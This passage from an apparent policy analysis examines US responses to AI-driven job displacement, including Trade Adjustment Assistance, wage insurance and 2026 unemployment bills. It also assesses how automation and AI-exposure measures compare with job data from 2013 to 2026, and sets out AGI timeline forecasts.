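The White House economists suggested exploring whether to extend Trade Adjustment Assistance to people displaced by automation. This federal programme, created in 1962, gave workers who had lost their jobs to foreign competition money for training and an income while they trained. Congress instead let the programme lapse. The law that reauthorized it in 2015, the year before the White House report, already contained a termination clause, as the Congressional Research Service's *Trade Adjustment Assistance for Workers* (2022) explains.

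The U.S. Department of Labor has been unable to certify new groups of workers since 1 July 2022. By 3 March 2025 it had a backlog of 1,147 petitions covering 192,296 workers, according to its *TAA Termination Impacts* (2025). Petitioners estimated the worker numbers, and the department cannot investigate whether trade caused the layoffs, so the backlog indicates demand but not how many people would have qualified. About 1,925 Electrolux employees in Tennessee were in a group that had already been certified, but they lost their eligibility because they still had their jobs on the cut-off date.

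Democrats have tried to bring the programme back. A House committee rejected an amendment to restore it by 24 votes to 19 in May 2025, according to the Office of Rep. Linda Sánchez's *Sánchez offers amendment to help workers displaced by Trump’s chaotic trade policies* (2025). Sánchez introduced a separate bill in March 2026, and the House referred it to the same committee, according to GovInfo's *Trade Adjustment Assistance Modernization Act* (2026).

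The closure also barred new applicants from a small wage insurance scheme, two years before economists published good evidence that it worked. Trade-displaced workers aged 50 or over could receive up to half the difference between their old and new wages for up to two years, without having to enter training. Younger workers could get only the standard package of training and extended unemployment benefits. Hyman, Kovak and Leive used that age limit as a natural experiment. People who lose a job at 49 and at 51 are much alike, so a sudden jump in employment at 50 is probably due to the insurance.

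Liberty Street Economics' *Wage Insurance* (2024), a post on the New York Federal Reserve's research blog, summarises a study that followed 76,500 workers from about 1,000 firms, using government records from 2007 to 2014. Eligibility for wage insurance raised the chance of having a job by 8 to 17 percentage points during the first two years. The effect faded to zero after four years, but by then eligible workers had earned over $18,000 (26 percent) more in total, not counting the subsidy. Most of the gain came from finding work sooner, as their first spell without a job was about three months shorter. Their new jobs were no worse than those that ineligible workers found.

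To check whether some other benefit that starts at 50 had caused the jump, the economists looked at workers whose petitions the government had denied, and who could not get wage insurance at any age. In that group, workers over 50 did no better than those under 50, according to NBER's *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* (2024).

Hyman and colleagues also estimated that the scheme paid for itself through higher tax receipts and lower spending on unemployment benefits. This is stronger evidence than the White House had for its training plan, but it comes from people of about 50 who had lost their jobs to trade, and it does not show how a 30-year-old displaced by software would respond. Employers might also respond to a national scheme by offering lower wages, knowing that the government would make up part of the difference, which would reduce the benefit to workers.

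### Unemployment insurance and the bills of 2026

Congress expanded unemployment insurance during the pandemic in 2020 but let the emergency benefits expire in 2021. On 23 October 2026 Senator Ron Wyden introduced a permanent reform, the *Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act*, and presented it as preparation for job losses from AI. The bill is close to the 2016 proposals. It would require every state to offer at least 26 weeks of benefits by 2028, have the federal government pay the full cost of extended benefits, and revise the rules for work-sharing. It would also pay "transition wages" to people who retrain.

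Under a new bill, unemployment benefits could last 52 weeks once unemployment reached 8.5 percent (Blake, 2026, *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears*). If that is the overall limit, the bill is less generous than Obama's plan, which would have allowed up to 78 weeks in the worst-hit states. The bill's three co-sponsors are all Democrats.

Senator Mark Kelly's bill goes further on funding. Supporters quoted in his office's *Make AI Work for Americans Act* (2026) describe a tax on large technology companies that would pay for an "AI Horizon Fund", job training and a stronger safety net. The 2016 report proposed higher taxes on capital in general, but did not propose that companies profiting from AI pay for the workers it displaces.

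Some later estimates are less well supported than those of 2016. *The Big Tech Oligarchs War Against Workers* (2025), by the Senate HELP Committee Minority Staff, concluded that AI and automation could replace nearly 100 million American jobs in ten years, including 89 percent of fast food and counter workers and 47 percent of truck drivers. The staff got these figures by asking ChatGPT to read federal job descriptions and predict which tasks machines could do, whereas Frey and Osborne had at least checked that their experts' judgements followed a consistent pattern.

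The second Trump administration has put more emphasis on growth and on tracking AI's effects. On taking office in 2025, it rescinded Biden's executive order on AI and rolled back many protections for workers, according to the Economic Policy Institute's *Protecting and empowering workers in an age of artificial intelligence*. Vice President JD Vance promised a "pro-worker growth path for AI" in February 2025 but gave no details. Trump's AI plan proposed a research hub to track AI adoption, displacement and wages. Tech Policy Press' *Trump's AI Plan Promises Jobs, Not a Seat at the Table* criticises the proposal for giving workers no say in how employers use the technology. Better data would still be useful, but a research hub does not support workers financially.

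Designers of any new programme will have to decide whether displaced workers must show that they lost their jobs because of AI. Trade Adjustment Assistance required an official finding that foreign competition had caused the job losses, and a version for AI would need a similar test. That test would be hard to apply, because a firm may adopt new software, lose customers and move work abroad in the same year. The White House economists warned in 2016 that the effects of AI would be difficult to separate from those of other changes. Unemployment insurance avoids this problem because it pays out whatever the cause of the job loss, and wage insurance open to all displaced workers would do the same.

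## How later measures and job data compare, 2017 to 2026

### Testing the automation scores

By 2018, five years of job figures were available to compare with Frey and Osborne's automation probabilities. *Behind the headline number* (Coelli and Borland, 2019) made that comparison and closely examined the method.

Coelli and Borland object mainly to the 70 hand labels. The Oxford group labelled 37 of the 70 occupations automatable, including accountants and auditors. According to O\*NET, accountants and auditors interview staff, advise managers and design accounting systems, so it is hard to see why the group thought machines could do the whole job. Coelli and Borland suspect that the machine learning researchers knew too little about the jobs. The group also had to assume that plenty of data was available, although gathering information is a large part of many professional jobs. Some of this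 criticism has dated. In 2019 Coelli and Borland treated interpreting a company's accounts as beyond AI, which few people would assume now.

The scores also conflict with Frey and Osborne's own theory that dexterity and awkward working positions protect a job from automation. Occupations that need more of these have higher automation probabilities. Coelli and Borland tried two simpler statistical models and still found that dexterity gave no protection, so they attribute this more to the labels than to the classifier.

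The totals also depend heavily on the cut-off. In Coelli and Borland's employment data, 48 percent of jobs are above 0.7, 64 percent are above 0.5, and 31 percent are above 0.9. Coelli and Borland also question the 9 percent estimate. They think it is lower than 47 percent mostly because the survey that Arntz and colleagues used sorts workers into only 39 broad occupation groups.

For the test itself, they took the change in employment from 2013 to 2018 in 701 occupations, gave larger occupations more weight, and fitted a line:

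growth in percent = 13.0 − 6.6 × automation probability

On this line, an occupation with a probability of 0 grew by 13 percent over the five years and one with a probability of 1 grew by about 6 percent. The scores were therefore related to growth, but they account for only about 2 percent of its variation. High-risk occupations as a group grew by about 7.4 percent.

Coelli and Borland then added an older way of sorting jobs, by whether the work is routine and whether it is mainly mental or manual. With those categories in the model, the effect of the automation probability fell from −6.6 to −2.7, too small to distinguish from zero. Their figures for the four kinds of work show why:

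| Kind of work | Examples | Share of jobs at high risk, 2013 | Job growth, 2013–18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-routine mental | Managers, professionals, technicians | 12% | 12% |
| Routine mental | Office and sales staff | 81% | 1% |
| Routine manual | Production workers, machine operators | 61% | 11% |
| Non-routine manual | Cleaners, cooks, care workers | 49% | 12% |

The scores were right about office and sales work, but economists already expected computers to take over routine mental tasks. The scores did not help predict changes in manual work over these five years. For example, Frey and Osborne had rated personal care aides at high risk, but the number of aides nearly doubled to over 2 million. This is a problem for the White House forecast, because cleaning, cooking and care work, much of it low-paid, grew as fast as professional work.

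The five-year test shows that the scores added little to what economists could have predicted without them. It doesn't refute the scores, because they were never meant to forecast employment.

In 2022 the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) published a study of 27 occupations that prominent writers on automation had used as examples of threatened work. Together these occupations grew from 31.2 million jobs in 2008 to 33.5 million in 2019, and their share of all employment stayed at about 21 percent. Fast food and counter jobs increased by 30 percent between 2008 and 2018. The number of maids and housekeeping cleaners barely changed, although robot vacuum cleaners had been available for 16 years. Telemarketing lost half its jobs, but BLS attributed this mostly to do-not-call registries and caller ID.

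BLS also calculated that an occupation has to shrink by about a quarter per decade to lose nearly half its jobs in 20 years, a loss on the scale of Frey and Osborne's 47 percent. It found that only 15 percent of occupations, with 9 percent of jobs, shrank that fast between 1999 and 2018. The 27 occupations are a weaker test of the scores themselves because they include lawyers and surgeons, whom Frey and Osborne had rated among the safest.

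### Frey and Osborne's reappraisal

Neither test covers the period after generative AI arrived. In February 2024, in *Generative AI and the Future of Work*, Frey and Osborne reconsidered their bottlenecks to automation in light of systems such as GPT-4, but did not respond to Coelli and Borland. In 2013 they had rated journalists, software engineers and art directors as being at low risk of automation. They now accepted that AI could do many social tasks that people do remotely, and creative work that recombines existing ideas. They still expected face-to-face persuasion, truly original ideas and complex manual work to remain hard to automate.

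They predicted lower pay, more than job losses, for many white-collar workers. They compared these workers to taxi drivers, whose knowledge of the streets stopped being an advantage when satellite navigation let anyone drive for Uber. Frey and his colleagues had found that drivers' hourly earnings fell by about 10 percent when Uber entered a city. A language model could similarly let novices produce adequate writing or design and undercut more skilled people. In 2016, the White House had also predicted lower pay, but for low-paid workers.

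In their reappraisal, Frey and Osborne thought language models might already be close to their limits, but later models have gone far beyond GPT-4. Their argument about physical work did not depend on that view. They expected companies to be much slower to trust AI on the road than in writing essays, because a fatal crash, unlike a false sentence, cannot be undone.

### Driving jobs since 2016

Heavy truck drivers were the largest group in the CEA's estimate of driving jobs under threat. The estimate used the count of 1,678,280 from BLS's *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2015*. By 2025 there were 2,062,040, according to officeblues' *Heavy and Tractor-Trailer Truck Drivers*, which republishes BLS data. That is an increase of 23 percent, while total employment rose by about 13 percent, to 155.5 million, according to BLS's *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026). The 2025 count of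 truck drivers excludes the self-employed, but it is still slightly higher than the number BLS projected for 2029 in its 2022 study, which included them.

By mid-2025, Waymo was carrying paying passengers in driverless taxis in several American cities, and Aurora had begun hauling commercial freight in Texas with driverless trucks. Both fleets were tiny compared with the number of human drivers.

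The CEA had said that the change might take decades, so its estimate could still prove right. But its assumption that automation threatened at least 80 percent of heavy truck jobs looks too high. BLS noted that the occupation also includes workers such as cement truck drivers, who do not drive the long highway routes that best suit automation.

The Commerce Department's 2017 paper *The Employment Impact of Autonomous Vehicles* counts 15.5 million workers, one in nine, in occupations that automated vehicles could affect. Of these, 3.8 million drove for a living, close to the 3.7 million in the CEA's table. The other 11.7 million, such as first responders, builders, repairers and home care aides, drove as part of other work. The department thought many of them might benefit from higher productivity or better working conditions. Its total is five times the CEA's upper figure because it counts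 everyone whose work might change, so it is not a more pessimistic estimate.

### From automation probability to exposure

Researchers who study AI have mostly shifted from asking whether a machine could take over an occupation to asking how much of its work overlaps with what AI can do. They call this overlap "exposure."

Edward Felten, Manav Raj and Robert Seamans built one of the best-known indexes. Felten was the deputy chief technology officer who had announced the White House's AI initiative in 2016, and Seamans had been a senior economist at the CEA. As del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025), in *AI and jobs*, explain in their review of such measures, the index starts with expert assessments of progress in applications of AI such as image recognition and language modelling. Online crowd workers then rated how closely each application relates to the human abilities in O\*NET,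 such as oral comprehension or arm-hand steadiness. This gives every ability a score, *a*. An occupation's exposure is the average of these scores, weighted by how important each ability is to the job, *w*:

exposure = Σ(*w* × *a*) / Σ*w*

The index gives high scores to jobs that rely on reading and reasoning and low scores to jobs that rely on strength. It does not distinguish between AI that replaces workers and AI that helps them.

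Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, looked at tasks instead of abilities. They asked a language model whether AI could get each task in O\*NET done at the same quality in half the time, and combined the answers into a score for each occupation. The method is quick to repeat as AI improves, but it relies on a model's estimate of its own abilities, which could be too high or too low.

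Two other measures fall between these and Frey and Osborne's. Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues asked people to rate how suitable individual tasks were for machine learning. Michael Webb searched AI patents for pairs of verbs and nouns, such as "diagnose" and "disease", and looked for the same pairs in O\*NET's task descriptions.

### Why the wage gradient reversed

Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues compared all of these with the median wage in each occupation. A correlation of 1 would mean that exposure rises linearly with the logarithm of pay, and −1 would mean that it falls linearly as the logarithm of pay rises.

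| Measure | What it scores | Correlation with pay |
|---|---|---|
| Frey and Osborne | Whether machines could do the whole job | −0.56 |
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Suitability of tasks for machine learning | −0.07 |
| Webb | Overlap of tasks with AI patents | 0.27 |
| Eloundou and colleagues | Tasks that AI could do in half the time | 0.42 |
| Felten and colleagues | Overlap of abilities with AI applications | 0.54 |

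Frey and Osborne's scores fall as pay rises, as did the bars in the CEA's 2016 chart, while the more recent measures increase with pay. Webb and Eloundou both find that exposure falls slightly among the highest paid.

Generative AI is the obvious explanation, because it is starting to match the human strengths that the White House economists expected to protect well-paid jobs. Language models now write, analyse and produce code, and Eloundou and colleagues found that occupations requiring writing and programming were the most exposed.

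But this can't be the whole explanation, because Felten's and Webb's indexes are older than ChatGPT. Frey and Osborne included robots, which mainly threaten manual work, whereas the later indexes cover only AI. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues cite research by Fossen and others that separates the technologies and finds that exposure to AI rises with pay, while exposure to robots and ordinary software falls as pay rises. A good part of the reversal therefore already existed in 2016, and the CEA missed it because it used one score for every kind of automation.

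The later measures also estimate exposure to AI instead of the probability of automation. A high automation probability meant that machines could do a job without the worker, but a surgeon or an engineer can have high exposure and get more done as a result. The positive correlations show that AI will affect well-paid work more, but not that well-paid people are more likely to lose their jobs.

Exposure scores also treat today's jobs as fixed. Frey and Osborne object to this with the example of lamplighters. Electric lights with individual switches made the job so easy that children could do it, and central substations then made it unnecessary. A task-by-task score would have missed this change, because nobody built a robot to climb ladders and light gas lamps. The same objection applies to Frey and Osborne's own 2013 scores, which came from descriptions of existing tasks.

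### The CEA's second attempt

In July 2024 the CEA, under President Biden, tried to separate workers whom AI might replace from those it might help. *Potential Labor Market Impacts of Artificial Intelligence* uses 41 work activities that O\*NET rates for every occupation and, following earlier work at the Pew Research Center, treats 16 of them as exposed to AI. An occupation's exposure is the average importance of those 16 activities minus the average importance of the other 25, after all the ratings are put on a common scale. The CEA classed the top quarter of occupations, which held 20 percent of jobs, as highly exposed.

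The CEA then added "performance requirements", meaning how difficult or complex the exposed activities are in a particular job. It assumed that AI will help people with the more demanding activities, because fully automating them would cost too much, and will replace people in the less demanding ones. The CEA called workers with high exposure and low requirements "potentially AI-vulnerable". They made up about a tenth of the workforce, from 9.4 percent in New England to 11.3 percent in the northern plains states and their neighbours.

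The second measure gives very different results. In architecture and engineering, 90 percent of workers are highly exposed but only 4 percent are vulnerable. Vulnerable workers are most concentrated in office support and transport, and women are more likely than men to be among them. Exposure is highest in the third and fourth tenths of the earnings scale, where more than a third of workers are highly exposed, often in jobs with low requirements such as bookkeeping and billing. Many of the manual jobs that the 2016 chart put at greatest risk are not on the list, because AI-exposed activities matter little in them.

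The CEA had some evidence for its classification. Employment in the vulnerable occupations had grown more slowly than in other exposed occupations, and by 2023 workers had become slightly less likely to move into them. But the slower growth went back nearly two decades, so AI cannot have started it. When the CEA compared industries, it found little sign that exposure had affected job growth in 2023.

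The assumption about difficulty is also open to question. The CEA acknowledged that employers save more by automating expensive workers, which could lead them to use AI in higher-paid jobs. The White House economists had raised the same possibility in 2016 but left it out of their forecast. In the CEA's scheme, the cost of automating difficult work protects highly paid people, so cheaper and more capable models make this shift more likely.

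### Jobs after ChatGPT

After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, economists could begin to study what happened to jobs instead of inferring it from task descriptions. According to del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, AI raised workers' productivity by 20 to 60 percent in controlled experiments and 15 to 30 percent in field experiments. More than 70 percent of the experiments used simple, well-defined tasks, so the gains in ordinary work may be smaller. Higher productivity can lead to fewer jobs or more, depending on how much extra work customers want.

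Freelance websites showed the clearest early losses. Demand for work that AI can easily replace, such as writing and translation, fell by 20 to 50 percent. Before generative AI, employment of interpreters and translators had been growing, by 49 percent between 2008 and 2018 according to BLS. Freelancing probably reacts faster than ordinary employment because a client can stop buying translations without dismissing anyone.

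Among employees, the strongest evidence of harm concerns young Americans. Using records from the payroll company ADP, Brynjolfsson and two colleagues at Stanford found that employment fell 13 percent among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, relative to workers of the same age in less exposed ones. The comparison controls for shocks to whole firms, so a bad year at one employer cannot explain the result. It is harder to rule out a slump in one type of work across many firms, and technology companies were cutting back after their pandemic hiring at about the same time.

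A Danish study found, by contrast, that any effects of chatbot use on earnings and hours were smaller than 1 percent, according to del Rio-Chanona and colleagues. For the study, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed workers in 11 exposed occupations about their use of chatbots and linked the answers to official records.

The two results conflict less than they seem to, because the Danish estimate averages over workers of all ages, most of whom already had jobs, while the American one covers only people just starting out. An employer can stop recruiting juniors without cutting anyone's pay or hours. Denmark's labour market also differs from America's, and both studies cover only the first few years of a technology that has improved quickly.

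If the American result holds up, it counts against the 2016 forecast that graduates would be fairly safe. The young people in the payroll study include software developers, who had trained for skilled work, as the report recommended.

Official projections are still mild. In January 2026 BLS projected that office and administrative jobs would fall by 761,900, or 3.9 percent, between 2024 and 2034, and sales jobs by 297,800, or 2 percent. Both groups had already stagnated in Coelli and Borland's data, so the projection mostly continues an old trend. BLS has missed sharp falls before. It projected a 3 percent drop in the number of computer programmers between 2008 and 2018, but the number fell 41 percent, mostly because of offshoring.

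### The 20-year forecast

In 2016 the White House thought broadly human-level AI was unlikely within 20 years, or before the end of 2036. Some prominent forecasters now expect it much sooner. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, uses "Minimal AGI" to mean, roughly, a system that can do the mental tasks people typically can. On 25 November 2026 he put the chance of Minimal AGI before 2028 at over 50 percent, with a provisional estimate of 65 percent, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives "Minimal AGI" before 2028 a 65% shot*.

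In the *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), forecasters at the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. They also thought that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless governments or companies deliberately slowed AI development.

Other forecasters are closer to the 2016 report's view. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute polled a panel for *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, asking when AI would beat 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, assuming that this happens by 2100. The median answer was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, who have outstanding records of prediction.

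Legg's and the panel's estimates differ partly because their milestones do. Legg's, matching what people can typically do, is easier than the panel's, beating the best tenth of professionals in every desk job. The 2016 wording could fit either. The White House forecast would fail if Legg's milestone were reached on his timetable, about nine years sooner than the forecast allowed, but it would hold on the panel's estimate, which is a decade past the forecast's limit.
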